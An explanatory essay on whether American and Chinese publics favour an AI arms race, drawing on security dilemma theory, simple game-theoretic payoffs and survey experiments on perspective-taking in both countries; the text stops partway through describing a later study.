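# Do the American and Chinese Publics Support an AI Arms Race?

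## The security dilemma and what it assumes about ordinary people

An AI arms race is a competition in which each country speeds up its AI work, military or general, because it fears the other's progress. The term usually refers to the United States and China competing over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Advocates of speed in both countries tend to assume that their own public supports them. Researchers can partly test that assumption with opinion polls and survey experiments. But most of the experiments run in both countries concern military moves in general, not AI, and most of the surveys about AI come from the United States.

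The ideas behind those experiments are older than the technology. They come from historians and political scientists who wanted to know why countries arm against each other even when they would rather not fight. These scholars used diplomatic history and simple game theory, mostly without polls.

### Why defensive arms frighten a rival

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022). Another political scientist, Robert Jervis, gave the idea its best-known form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that much of what one state does to feel safer makes another less safe, so both can end up worse off even though neither meant harm. Jervis contrasted this with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows and avoid dark streets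 without making their neighbors less safe.

A navy is different because a fleet large enough to keep shipping lanes open can also raid coasts, seize colonies and choke off trade. Britain needed such a fleet before the First World War. When Germany began building a powerful navy, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but he thought the British often overlooked what every German planner knew, that Britain could hold Germany's colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel.

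The security dilemma arises partly because the same weapons can serve both defence and attack. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, point out that even a shield is part of an attack when the person carrying it also has a sword. The administration of George W. Bush presented missile defence as protection against a limited strike from Iran or North Korea. Its critics saw that the same system could also work together with American nuclear missiles in a disarming first strike.

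The security dilemma is also psychological, and the early theorists emphasized different causes of the fear behind it. Herz thought fear came from the situation, because groups with nobody above them to keep the peace must kill or perish. Herbert Butterfield, a British historian writing at about the same time, put more emphasis on a failure of imagination. In a passage that Jervis quotes in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Butterfield wrote that you feel your own fear of the other party vividly but "cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear". His nervousness makes no sense to you because you know you mean no harm, but he can't see inside your mind and so never has that assurance.

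Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, told a Senate hearing in 1949 that the treaty founding NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression. He added that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. Jervis found two linked failures of empathy in the exchange. The speaker does not see that his own side's arms could alarm anyone, and therefore takes the other side's alarm as proof of bad intentions. Later researchers use the term "security dilemma thinking" for this combination of reading a rival's moves as hostile and assuming that one's own similar moves look defensive.

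Misreading another country's intentions makes an arms buildup worse, but a buildup can happen without it. In a tribute to Jervis in *Tribalism Among Nations*, Wright (2021) explains that a government may correctly judge that its neighbour is peaceful today and still not know who will govern it in ten years. Some extra weapons then look prudent to the government that buys them.

### Two models with opposite advice

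Political scientists have two standard accounts of how a rival's military expansion can lead to conflict. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, notes from a course on American foreign policy, compares them. In the spiral model, conflict grows out of fear. One side threatens or punishes the other, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other side becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively, and the first concludes that its punishment was too mild. Two countries with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way. In the deterrence model, conflict starts when one side appears weak. It makes a concession to calm things down, and the other side infers that pressure works and demands more. The demands continue even after the first side has lost patience and begun to mean its threats.

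Believers in the first model recommend reassurance, believers in the second recommend firmness, and each side thinks the other's policy causes the conflict it is meant to prevent. The dispute can't be settled in general, because both kinds of conflict occur. Jervis concluded that scholars arguing over the Cold War disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, rather than about morals or theories of international relations. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) makes the same distinction for China and Russia, noting that the standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, while an insecure state poses a harder problem.

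The course notes add that concessions are more dangerous when the other state is strong, when it knows its demands are illegitimate, and when its gains, such as territory, make it better able to take more. The notes also suggest that conciliation may be the safer course when an aggressor does not think of itself as one.

People who know about the security dilemma can still misjudge an adversary. British leaders in the 1930s had concluded from the First World War that misunderstanding starts wars, and according to Jervis this inclined them to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but Hitler's Germany was not.

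Some evidence suggests that people's first instinct is to be firm. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, combined an experiment that put people under time pressure with a survey of thinking styles, a large-scale text analysis of American foreign policy elites in the Cold War and a case study of Ronald Reagan. It found that intuitive judgement was associated with retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought was associated with diplomacy. Most people answer surveys quickly, so a poll that finds the public combative may partly reflect this first instinct.

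### A worked example

In a numerical example, two countries each choose whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one country's payoffs, and its rival's are symmetric.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Our country holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Our country races** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for both sides. Game theorists call this situation a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who all eat well if they trap a stag together, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry.

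Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is worth more only when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance of restraint at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing. It will race, even though its most preferred outcome is that neither side does. If the rival makes the same estimate, both will race and get 2.

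The threshold depends heavily on the zero in the top right corner. Raising it to 1, so that a country that holds back alone is hurt less badly, lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one half. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force in the security dilemma, and he gave the hydrogen bomb as an example. The two sides in that debate disagreed, in effect, about this payoff. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Russians got there first.

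If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which exceeds 4*p* by at least one point at every value of *p*. Trust no longer helps, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The ways out involve changing the situation, and Jervis mentions playing the game repeatedly with no fixed end, breaking a large bargain into small steps so that one betrayal does little harm, and inspection.

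People can also get the table wrong by leaving out an outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum assessed a race with Russia to build railways towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would follow if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and favoured building without considering the case in which neither did.

Part of the dispute over AI is about which of these games the two countries are playing. Someone who expects the first country with a very powerful system to gain a large and lasting advantage would put a 5 in the bottom left cell. Someone who thinks that any lead would be short, or that hurrying is itself dangerous, would consider 3 more accurate. Someone who fears that an all-out race would end in disaster for both countries would make the bottom right cell the worst outcome. If each side is still tempted to race alone, the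 game becomes what theorists call Chicken, where each tries to convince the other that it won't swerve.

Pascal and Hwang's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019) rejected the arms race framing because AI is a bundle of techniques, with uses from image recognition to composing music, and it is far from clear what winning would consist of. It also predicted that AI would bring only incremental improvements to weapons for the foreseeable future. That forecast is dated, but the question of what winning would mean still applies. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers on the race towards AI of broadly human ability, shows how little specialists agree even now. Its contributors differ on whether the greater danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before such systems arrive, though collectively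 they argue that traditional arms control is a poor fit.

### Whether the dilemma can be eased

Jervis's own answer was that it depends on two conditions, and the work that grew from that answer is called offence-defence theory. The first condition is whether attacking is easier than defending. If a dollar of defence more than cancels a dollar of attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the process settles down. If attack is cheaper, or if striking first decides the war, waiting is dangerous for both sides. The second is whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

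Leaders' beliefs about these conditions can matter as much as the facts. In 1914 most European decision-makers thought whoever moved first would have the advantage, and they acted on that belief. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if the decision-makers had known this, the armies would have rushed for their own trenches. General-purpose AI seems unlikely to meet the second condition, because a system that finds security flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

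Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, rejects this approach. As a structural realist, he explains what states do by the structure of the international system, which has no authority above states, rather than by their leaders or domestic politics. He finds that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always causes them to compete. An older line of reasoning leads to the same conclusion. Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

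Booth and Wheeler are more hopeful. They point to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to see why Soviet forces frightened the West, offered to remove the most threatening of them and so began to wind down the Cold War. They also point to Western Europe, where old enemies no longer aim weapons at each other. Neither case refutes Rosato, because his "almost" allows for exceptions like Gorbachev, and the members of the European Union are hardly great powers in his sense. But if he is right, public opinion can change less, because Washington and Beijing would compete over AI whatever their citizens thought of each other. Surveys of the two publics are most informative if beliefs partly drive the competition.

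### From states to people

When a theorist writes that China fears the United States, this must be shorthand for what particular people believe and do, because a state has no fears of its own. Social scientists call these beliefs and choices the microfoundations of a theory about states. In *Microfoundations in international relations*, Kertzer (2017) notes that many theories of international politics rely on microfoundations, often without spelling them out, though he does not insist that every theory be tested on individuals.

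The security dilemma, at least in Butterfield's version, implies three claims about individuals. The first is that people misread the rival's motives. Jervis proposed that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and that they attribute a rival's unwelcome actions to its ambitions and seldom to a reaction against what they did first. The second is that people overestimate how harmless they look to others. They believe their own intentions are peaceful and assume that others can see this. The third is that these beliefs about the other side lead people to favour more arms or a tougher line. This last claim needs its own test, because a person can believe that China is hostile and still not want to spend more on weapons.

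Jervis was wary of pushing this too far. He complained that the spiral theorists of his day forgot that states are not individuals, and he allowed that suspicion may be sensible even when it is usually mistaken, if trusting the wrong country would be far worse than a needless round of arms-building. He was also writing about statesmen, so applying his claims to ordinary citizens takes a further step. The best support for that step comes from *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer 2022), which pooled 162 paired comparisons from experiments on political elites and the mass public. It found that political scientists had overstated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. This makes the public a reasonable stand-in for leaders' psychology, but it doesn't show whether leaders listen to the public.

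Beliefs about an adversary's motives do change. Jervis cites figures from the 1970s showing that 36 per cent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand.

### What "supporting a race" can mean

Pollsters ask several different questions about AI, and newspapers tend to report the answers as if they were interchangeable. At least four attitudes can be mistaken for support for an AI arms race.

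| Attitude | Sample question |
|---|---|
| **Wanting to lead**: it matters that one's country is ahead, with no cost mentioned | How important is it that the United States leads the world in AI? |
| **Accepting risk to lead**: speed comes before safety or regulation when the two conflict | Should companies build AI faster to stay ahead of China, even with less safety testing? |
| **Matching a rival**: one's country should have a programme because another has it or is building it | If China is developing AI weapons, should the United States develop them too? |
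| **Accepting mutual limits**: restraint is acceptable on condition that the other side is restrained too | Would you support a limit on the most powerful AI if China accepted the same limit? |

Almost anyone can say yes to the question about leading, because it doesn't ask them to give anything up, just as almost anyone would like their country to win more Olympic medals. A yes to the question about safety testing is a much stronger statement. One person might sensibly agree to both matching and mutual limits, even though the two questions sound like opposites. Under the payoffs in the first table (4, 3, 2 and 0), the best move is to race if the other side races and to hold back if it holds back.

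Support for mutual limits also does not show whether a person would want their own country to stop if the rival did. A person with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs would welcome a binding limit on both sides, because it would give them 4 instead of 2, but would still want to cheat if cheating were safe. To tell the two kinds of respondent apart, a pollster would have to ask whether their country should press ahead if the rival had already stopped. So a poll in which large majorities want to lead in AI is compatible with a public that wants a race, one that dreads a race but expects it anyway, or one that has not thought much about it.

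### How a survey experiment works

An ordinary poll records what people think but cannot easily show why, because people who fear China differ in many other ways from people who do not. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns respondents to read different texts or answer different questions, then compares the groups. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, the researcher can attribute a difference in their answers to the text or question.

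In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 respondents, half read a short paragraph about a new AI weapon, and the other half read the same paragraph plus a sentence stating that China is already building one. If 45 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second want the United States to build the weapon, the sentence's estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. In a parallel experiment, researchers run the same design in two countries with the roles swapped, so Americans read about a Chinese move and Chinese respondents read about the equivalent American one. Kertzer and two colleagues used parallel experiments to study perspective-taking, the deliberate effort to think through how a situation looks to the other side.

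Random assignment makes the groups comparable with each other but not representative of the country. Representative samples ideally come from a probability panel, which recruits its members by random sampling, but many studies use cheaper opt-in panels of volunteers. Censorship adds the problem of preference falsification, where people give a safe answer instead of their real opinion. If they do so equally in both groups, the difference between the groups may still be accurate even though the percentages are misleading. But if nearly everyone gives the approved answer whichever text they read, the results can fail to show a real effect.

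Another concern is that people may respond differently to invented scenarios than to real events. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) tested this by rerunning a range of survey experiments with more and less realistic scenarios. It found no evidence that presenting a situation as hypothetical substantively changed the results. However, extra background detail shrank the effects, and naming real countries altered them in some situations. A one-sentence message about China in a bare vignette may therefore sway people more than the same message would amid a week's other news.

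## An experiment on seeing the other side's view in China and the United States

Butterfield blamed the security dilemma partly on a failure of imagination. If he was right, the natural remedy is for people to imagine the other side's position before they decide what to do. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* describes a growing number of scholars and commentators who think leaders and publics would promote peace by doing this. Baker (2019), in *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De-escalation*, also sees empathy as a way out of the dilemma.

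Kertzer and two other political scientists, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, tested the remedy on ordinary people in both countries. They published the results, based on data from 2016, as *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* in the journal *World Politics* in April 2024. Their survey experiment was about military confrontation, not AI, but it is relevant to an AI race because it tests whether the two publics reason about each other as the security dilemma requires. Abbe (2026) describes the experiment in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College Press monograph, and compares it with laboratory research on rivalry and negotiation.

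### The scenarios and the exercise

Respondents in each country considered a conflict between the United States and China. The researchers used one setting close to China, the South China Sea, and one in the United States, Hawaii, because a country's forces tend to look more defensive near home than across an ocean. If the study had used only the South China Sea, it would be unclear whether Chinese respondents distrusted Americans or just disliked having them so close.

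The survey measured respondents' beliefs about motives and policy. The questions about motives covered whether each side was acting to protect itself or to gain at the other's expense. The policy questions included how the respondent's own country should respond if the rival de-escalated. To induce perspective-taking, the researchers had respondents consider the other side's perceptions before giving their own views.

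The exercise asked participants to think about the other side's view, not to feel sorry for the other side. Abbe divides empathy into seeing another person's point of view, caring about them and sharing their feelings, and notes that people can do the first without the other two. For example, a general may work out what an enemy fears in order to exploit it.

"The other side's perceptions" can also mean more than one thing. Until 2020 the US Army ran a course at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, that trained its people to think like an adversary. Abbe explains that the course included a technique called the "four ways of seeing", which separates four questions that are easily confused.

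| | About us | About them |
|---|---|---|
| **Our view** | How we see ourselves | How we see them |
| **Their view** | How they see us | How they see themselves |

Perspective-taking directs attention to the bottom row, but the two cells in that row can lead to different conclusions. A Chinese respondent who thinks about how Americans see themselves may conclude that Americans believe they are keeping the sea lanes open. If the same respondent thinks about how Americans see China, the conclusion may be that Americans regard China as a menace, which is unlikely to be reassuring.

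### Each public trusts its own motives

American and Chinese respondents both attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones, according to Abbe, and the security dilemma depends on this asymmetry.

| | American respondents | Chinese respondents |
|---|---|---|
| **Motives behind American actions** | Defensive | Offensive |
| **Motives behind Chinese actions** | Offensive | Defensive |

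The experiment was run in both countries, and the two publics disagree about the motives of each. At least one public must therefore be wrong about the United States, and at least one must be wrong about China. A survey of Americans alone could not have shown this. It would have produced only the left-hand column, and Americans might have been right that the United States was defending itself and China was expanding.

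The same public could be mistaken both times, though. If the innocent explanation is true, every American answer in the table is correct and every Chinese answer is mistaken, and the reverse is equally possible. The researchers therefore say only that their evidence is consistent with the security dilemma, not that both publics misperceive. As Jervis observed of the Cold War, the disagreement is about what the other country wants, and a survey of citizens can't settle that.

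The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian and had visited the Soviet Union, described this pattern in 1961. He reported that the Russians' distorted picture of America was "curiously similar to our view of them". Abbe also describes a 2012 study of American adults by Daniel Ames and colleagues about military activity in the South China Sea. The participants preferred de-escalation but generally thought that Chinese citizens wanted their country to escalate unilaterally. Those who felt similar to Chinese people tended to assume that the Chinese shared their preferences, while those who felt different relied on a stereotype of the Chinese as competitive and determined to dominate.

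That study suggests the asymmetry arises because people know their own wish for calm directly, but assume others share it only if they think the others are like them. Otherwise, they rely on what they already believe about the group. Ames and his colleagues found the same tendency in related experiments on other groups, at least when people had little information about the person they were judging. Few Americans or Chinese know much about each other. Language is a barrier, and travel between the two countries has declined since the pandemic began.

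In the 2016 experiment, Chinese respondents took a far more negative view of American intentions than Americans took of Chinese intentions. This difference mattered once the researchers introduced perspective-taking.

### The same exercise, opposite effects

American respondents who had considered the Chinese view were more inclined to answer a Chinese step back with an American one, which is roughly what advocates of perspective-taking hope for. Chinese respondents who had considered the American view were instead more inclined to escalate in response to an American step back. Abbe reports the direction of these changes but not their size, which matters because a shift of two percentage points would mean much less for policy than a shift of twenty.

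The explanation depends on how people interpret a conciliatory act. Suppose that the United States withdraws ships from a disputed area. Someone who takes this as evidence about trust may conclude that the Americans are willing to run a small risk for peace, and favor returning the gesture. Someone who takes it as evidence about resolve, meaning the will to stand firm, may conclude that the Americans have less of it than they pretended, and favor pushing harder. In Abbe's account, Chinese respondents already tended to see American actions as signals of resolve, and perspective-taking strengthened that tendency, so de-escalation looked like weakness to them.

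Some arithmetic shows how careful thought could have this result without anyone being irrational. Under the Stag Hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Suppose a citizen starts out thinking there is an even chance that the rival is peaceful and will hold back, or predatory and will race. The rival then withdraws some ships. If a peaceful rival would do this 60 per cent of the time and a predatory one only 20 per cent, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the rival is peaceful:

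0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

That probability is above two-thirds, so the citizen should favour restraint. But suppose the citizen considers the rival's perspective and decides that a predatory government would also withdraw 60 per cent of the time, because its fleet is overstretched. The withdrawal is then no evidence either way, so the probability stays at 0.5 and racing is the better choice.

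To become more aggressive than before, as the Chinese respondents did, the citizen must not only fail to be reassured but also think there is something to gain. If a rival that has started to retreat will keep retreating, racing alone might be worth 5 instead of 3, which would turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is the deterrence model from the perspective of the side applying the pressure.

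Two versions of the study's abstract describe these results differently. The one on Kertzer's website calls the evidence for the security dilemma "especially pronounced among Chinese respondents" and says that perspective-taking can often lead to escalation. The one on Kai Quek's University of Hong Kong page mentions the publics of both countries without saying where the evidence is stronger, and says that perspective-taking can backfire when people perceive threats to their identities and goals. An older copy of Kertzer's site, from before the article was published, already had the first version.

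The results support both versions' descriptions of the asymmetry, which appeared in both countries. Chinese respondents held the more negative view of their rival. The wording on Quek's page fits the perspective-taking results better. The word "often" in the other version suggests a general tendency to escalate, but the exercise made American respondents more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory step. A condition that held more strongly in China than in the United States would explain both results.

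### How thinking about a rival can harden people

The researchers propose that the condition is a threat to either goals or identity. People's goals are threatened when the other side wants something their own side also wants, such as control of a stretch of sea. Their identity is threatened when the other side's view of their country clashes with their own. The researchers argue that disputes between states often involve both threats, and that either one brings to mind what people already know about conflict. People who then try to think as the rival does will draw on that knowledge and picture an opponent who is planning something.

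Understanding a competitor's goals helps only when it reveals something both sides could have. If two people want the last seat on a flight, the better each understands how badly the other wants it, the faster each will run. People in competition are poor at finding outcomes that suit both sides. Negotiation researchers describe a "fixed-pie bias", the assumption that whatever one side gains the other must lose. In one study that Abbe cites, American negotiators with this bias judged their counterparts' interests less accurately and sought less information about them, while overestimating their own understanding of the issues.

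With identity, by contrast, the harm comes from the content of the other side's view. For example, a Chinese citizen may believe that China is a peaceful country recovering what belongs to it. To take the American perspective, this person has to imagine someone who sees China as the aggressor. The citizen could wonder whether the American has a point, but it is more comfortable to decide that anyone who thinks this must be prejudiced or hostile. A citizen who decides this ends up trusting Americans less than before.

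Laboratory evidence supports the view that competition reverses the effect of perspective-taking more generally. In an experiment by Binghai Sun and colleagues, students in China's Zhejiang province decided how much money to send to a partner. Taking the partner's perspective made them send more when the situation was cooperative but less when it was competitive. The researchers attributed the loss of trust to a belief that the opponent was not benevolent. Abbe treats this as a study within one culture, so hostility towards Americans can't explain the result.

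Western participants can react similarly. Jason Pierce and colleagues called perspective-taking a "relational amplifier" because it helped people find shared interests when they cooperated and drew their attention to threats when they competed. In competition, it made participants more willing to lie to their counterparts, apparently because they expected to need protection from a selfish opponent. They also became more willing to deceive in ways unrelated to the contest.

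A simulated arms race produced a more encouraging result. Debra Gilin and colleagues had Canadian participants play several rounds against an "enemy" and told them to maximise their own gains. Individuals who were better at perspective-taking gained more for themselves. When both members of a pair took the other's perspective, the pair achieved greater joint gains and more peaceful outcomes. However, pairs who felt more empathy for each other had fewer peaceful outcomes.

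These pairs negotiated face to face, which may explain why they did better than the Chinese respondents in 2016. A player who misjudges an opponent can ask a question, watch the reaction and revise the guess. Someone filling in a survey can only imagine the other side's view, based on what they already believe. Abbe recommends "perspective seeking", which means gathering information that could prove one's picture of the other side wrong. A meta-analysis that included the Canadian study found that perspective-taking helps the person who does it across a wide range of negotiations, but produces gains for both sides only when they see the task as collaborative.

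### Why the two publics differed

Random assignment can't show why the effect differed between the two countries, because nationality was not randomly assigned. Any difference between the two publics could be the cause.

A difference in perspective-taking skill is an unlikely explanation. Psychologists often measure this skill with the "director task", in which one person tells another which objects to move around a grid. Some of the objects are visible only to the person moving them, who has to remember that the director can't mean those. In a study of Chinese and non-Asian American students, 65 per cent of the Americans moved a wrong object or had to ask for clarification. Only one Chinese participant did so, on a single trial. Another team found similar biases in Taiwanese and British adults, so the Chinese advantage may depend on the task. Still, neither study suggests that the Chinese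 respondents were bad at seeing another point of view.

General habits of explaining behaviour don't account for the result either. According to the research that Abbe reviews, Americans tend to attribute behaviour to a person's character, while East Asians consider a wider range of causes, including circumstances. On that basis, Chinese respondents should have been readier to see an American deployment as a reaction to events, but they were more suspicious than the Americans.

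One cultural finding does fit the experiment's result. Cynthia Wang and colleagues asked American and Singaporean participants to write about the world as a man in a photograph would see it. The Singaporeans took on the role more readily, but the Americans afterwards endorsed fewer stereotypes about age and race. The researchers attributed this to relational mobility, the ease with which people in a society form new relationships. Where people mostly stay within established circles, perspective-taking may help them get along with insiders without changing how they see outsiders. If China resembles Singapore in this respect, taking the other side's view would have weakened stereotypes among American respondents but not Chinese ones. But another Singaporean study linked greater perspective-taking to less stereotyping, so the explanation is shaky.

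Beliefs about the rival are a simpler possible explanation. Chinese respondents started with a much worse opinion of American intentions, and in the studies from Zhejiang and elsewhere, people in a single society reacted in opposite ways depending on whether they saw a partner or an opponent. Ideas about patriotism may add to this. *What is a Patriot?*, a 2024 study by Eddy Yeung, Quek and Mengqiao Wang listed on the University of Hong Kong page, found that most Chinese respondents, and about a third of Americans, understood patriotism as what scholars would call nationalism. Those who did were more hawkish on foreign policy. If more Chinese than American respondents equate being a good citizen with supporting their country's standing against others, more of them will see an American move as a threat to their identity.

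Chinese citizens seem to respond to how a rival describes its own retreat, as well as to the retreat itself. During the US-China trade war, John Koo and Quek tested whether governments could reduce the political damage from backing down by presenting it to their publics as a win. This worked for the Chinese government. But when the United States used the same language, it could undermine Beijing's efforts to calm the dispute, even if Washington was the one backing down.

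If prior hostility is the cause, Americans who became more hostile to China should start to react as the Chinese did in 2016. Abbe thinks this may already have happened. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans calling China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024. The share with a favourable view has since recovered, from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2026, but 71 per cent still have an unfavourable view. Someone may view China unfavourably because of how its government treats its own citizens, without believing that its military moves are offensive. Still, the more hopeful American result dates from before these attitudes hardened, and it may no longer hold.

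### A reanalysis that points the other way

*Patriotism or Pressure?*, a preprint from September 2025, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that perspective-taking reduces preferences for escalation. It examines how patriotism and views of the security dilemma affect Chinese citizens' support for escalation in the South China Sea. Its abstract describes the material as replication data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States. That description closely fits the 2016 experiment, but the abstract does not name it.

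The two sets of findings may not conflict, because they may concern support for escalation in different situations. The harmful effect that Abbe describes concerned how Chinese respondents would react to an American step back. The exercise might make people more eager to press an advantage when the Americans withdraw, but less eager to escalate in general or after a hostile American move. An analysis that combined all these situations could show that the exercise reduced support for escalation overall.

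Combining the two countries' results could also hide a difference between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perspective-taking lowers support for escalation by 10 percentage points among 1,000 Americans and raises it by 4 points among 1,000 Chinese. The average across all 2,000 is a fall of 3 points. A researcher who reported only that average would conclude that the exercise reduces support for escalation, even though it increased support in China. The preprint's abstract gives only a single overall effect, so either explanation remains possible. The preprint's result is a reason for caution about how broadly perspective-taking backfires, but it does not overturn the original finding.

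In the standard account, perspective-taking changes what people believe about the rival's motives, and the new belief changes the policy they want. The preprint *Patriotism or Pressure?* tested this with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that only a limited part passed through perceptions of the security dilemma. If that is right, people can change the policy they want without changing their view of the rival much. Such estimates are fragile, because the researchers could randomly assign the exercise but not the beliefs that followed from it.

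Nationalism predicted support for escalation more consistently than perspective-taking reduced it. The link with nationalism is only a correlation, and it was stronger among people who attributed hostile motives to the other side. In the preprint's game-theoretic simulations, a moderate rise in nationalism made mutual escalation significantly more likely. That result depends on assumptions about how governments react to opinion, and Washington and Beijing may not react that way.

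### From warships to AI

The finding about motives probably applies to AI better than the finding about perspective-taking. The asymmetry seems to require only a distrusted rival and an act that could be defensive or offensive, and a large AI programme is at least as ambiguous as a naval deployment. The asymmetry is also unlikely to be peculiar to 2016, because Mark Bell and Quek found similar threat perceptions in both countries in 2020 and 2023. An American who considers American AI a safeguard and Chinese AI a weapon would be reasoning as these respondents did about ships. But the experiment did not cover AI, and people may hold views about AI, such as fear of the technology itself, that they do not hold about navies.

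The harmful effect of perspective-taking depends on respondents feeling threatened, and AI may threaten them differently than a territorial dispute does. Claims to territory often rest on history and national pride. Fewer people are likely to feel that way about who trains the largest AI model, which would make perspective-taking less likely to backfire. But people who believe that the leader in AI will dominate the century see much more at stake in AI than in a maritime dispute.

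The experiment comes closest to measuring acceptance of mutual limits, one of the attitudes that people confuse with support for a race. Both concern what one's own country should do if the other shows restraint. But a mutual limit binds both sides at once, whereas the respondents in 2016 were reacting to a rival that had moved first. The Chinese reaction is therefore better evidence of how the Chinese public might respond to a unilateral American pause than of how it might respond to a negotiated agreement, in which neither side has to look as if it gave way.

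A unilateral pause in AI would be much harder to verify than a naval withdrawal, because satellites can confirm that ships have left, but outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has stopped training a model. A suspicious citizen who hears of an American pause could see it as a sign of trust or weakness, or decide that it never happened.

Experiments listed on Kertzer's website suggest that deliberating in groups may not help officials correct the errors that individuals make alone. In three large group experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices, whether or not the group had a leader. In a separate study of how people judge an adversary's resolve, groups began with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when new information arrived. If a committee has already decided that a rival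 is determined to win in AI, a conciliatory signal may have less effect on it than on the citizens it represents.

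## Later tests of whether seeing the other side's view helps

In the 2016 experiment, considering the other side's view made Americans more conciliatory but Chinese respondents more willing to escalate. Later researchers have studied whether the American result holds in other situations and why the exercise can go wrong. None of their work is about AI, and most of it took place in the United States.

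### A treaty with China or India

The political scientists Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked Americans to judge a hypothetical but realistic treaty rather than a confrontation. Respondents said how much they supported the United States accepting the treaty's requirements. One version was about reducing carbon emissions. The other would have stopped the development and production of tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for the battlefield. Some respondents first had to take the perspective of the political leader of China or India.

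Casler and Groves presented results from 4,788 respondents in 2021. The sample had grown to 6,292, in three waves, by the time the *Journal of Politics* published *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* in 2023. They had registered their predictions in advance. They expected the exercise to raise support for the treaties, most of all among Independents and moderate Republicans. Strong partisans hold firmer views, so a prompt should move them less, and Democrats tend to favour international agreements already, which leaves less room for an increase.

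The results matched. The exercise raised overall support only modestly, and the whole increase came from people with weak party attachments. Independents and moderate Republicans moved most, by what Casler and Groves call "quite a large shift". Strong partisans of either party hardly moved. A large shift in one group can produce a small one overall. For example, if a third of respondents moved by 9 points and nobody else moved, the average would move by 3.

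The pattern was the same for both treaties and, more surprisingly, for both countries. India is not a military rival of the United States, so if rivalry alone made perspective-taking backfire, taking the Chinese leader's perspective should have worked worse than taking the Indian leader's. The situation may matter more than the country, because people considering a treaty think about what both sides could gain, while people considering a standoff at sea think about who will give way.

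This result is more hopeful than the two-country experiment in one respect. It suggests that Americans can consider China's view and become readier to accept a limit on their own weapons, which is close to accepting mutual limits on AI. But the effect was small, and it adds little new about Americans because they had also become more conciliatory in 2016. Casler and Groves surveyed nobody in China, so they can't say whether a treaty would have softened the Chinese reaction.

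They also found that people who described themselves as empathetic supported treaties considerably more. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because Democrats tend to be more empathetic and to like international cooperation more.

Further tests suggested that the exercise worked mainly by making respondents feel warmer towards the other country, and much less by prompting them to think strategically.

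### Trying to understand and succeeding

Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested whether people who try to see the other side's view come closer to the truth, as most advice to do so assumes. Researchers can rarely test this with a foreign rival, because nobody knows for certain what the rival's leaders think. Landau-Wells instead used a question whose answer she could check, which was why some Americans feel threatened by climate change or illegal immigration.

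Each of her 839 participants first rated how dangerous one of the two issues was, from 0 to 100. Half then rated nine possible concerns, such as bodily harm, loss of money or their group's loss of status, by how relevant each was to them. The other half rated the same concerns as they believed people worried about the issue would.

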